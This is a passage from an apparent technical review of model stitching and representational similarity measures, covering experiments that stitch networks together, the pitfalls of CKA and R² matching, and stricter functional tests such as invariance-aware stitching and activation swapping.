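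They also replaced the source network with random noise, made by drawing one random vector for each class and adding small variations to it. They stitched this noise into an ImageNet classifier whose own accuracy was 76.13%. Accuracy was below 5% when the noise entered before either of the first two blocks, 96.59% before the third block, and 100% at every later point. An ImageNet classifier could also feed a network that recognises birdsong from pictures of the sound, but only late in the network. Joined just before the final classification layer, the two sorted photographs into ten classes with 88.40% accuracy, while the birdsong network scored 77.98% on birdsong. Joined before any of the first three blocks, they reached at most 25%.

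Stitching did not work for every combination. A network trained on images with altered textures reached at most 49.17% accuracy when stitched into the ordinary ImageNet classifier. Smith and colleagues suggest that stitching succeeds when the source separates the classes into tight clusters, whatever information it uses. Accuracy fell when they spread the noise clusters out more.

Algebra supports this explanation. If the averages of ten classes are linearly independent, a linear map can send each one to any point, including one that the target's later layers assign to the desired class.

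Class clusters can inflate direct matching scores too. If class membership accounts for 60% of the target's variance, a source that encodes only the class can reach an R² of 0.6. As an extra control, shuffling inputs only within each class shows how much R² comes from the class alone. This matters for vision models because Mahner and colleagues found that dimensions that recurred across more models also tended to follow object categories more closely (a rank correlation of 0.63).

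*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* confirms that direct matching can mislead and proposes a stricter test. One of its source networks learned to classify CIFAR-10 images from a coloured pixel that indicated the class. In deep layers, this network's activations could still replace those of an ordinary classifier under every standard way of fitting the map. The stricter test fits the map on artificial images, each made by adjusting random noise until the source network's activations are almost the same as for a real image. It then tests the map on ordinary images.

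The pixel-reading network may classify an artificial image as a cat when the ordinary network does not, so the two networks' activations no longer correspond. Agreement in deep layers fell to chance, except when the fit used the true labels and ignored the target network's response. The same images could be used to test a lasso map, but nobody has an independent measure of functional similarity to check the test against.

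### What functional tests catch

These failures are a reason to distrust a successful stitch, but functional tests are still useful. A failed stitch is informative if the fitting has converged, and activations can look alike even when the networks can't use each other's information equally well.

*What the Primary Lund Plane Omits* (2026) gives an example from particle physics, comparing two transformers that classify jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. One transformer receives a reduced description of each jet. CKA between the two rose from 0.76 to 0.93 with depth. However, when the reduced-input transformer fed the full-input one, performance hardly changed with depth, and the combination rejected less than half as much background as the full-input transformer did alone. Judged by CKA alone, the deeper layers would have seemed nearly interchangeable.

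A very good activation fit seems to be enough to preserve function. In the experiments by Almudévar and Ortega, the probability that a stitched network kept over 95% of the target's accuracy approached 1 as R² approached 1. Many stitches also worked at low R², because classification needs only part of the information in a layer. R² is therefore least reliable as a guide to function in the middle range, where most published sparse maps lie.

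Exchanging activations in both directions is a more demanding functional test than one-way stitching. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) learns a rotation for each network that collects the information behind its behaviour into a few dimensions. It then swaps only those dimensions between networks and checks whether each network behaves accordingly. In recurrent networks trained to count, swapping worked with as few as four dimensions, while a one-way stitch was nearly perfect with a rank-2 map.

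Hidden states in recurrent networks and transformers trained on the same counting task looked fairly similar by CKA, but swapping them mostly failed. The recurrent network carries a running count from one step to the next, whereas the transformer recomputes the count at every step, so changing its hidden state at one step doesn't change the later count.
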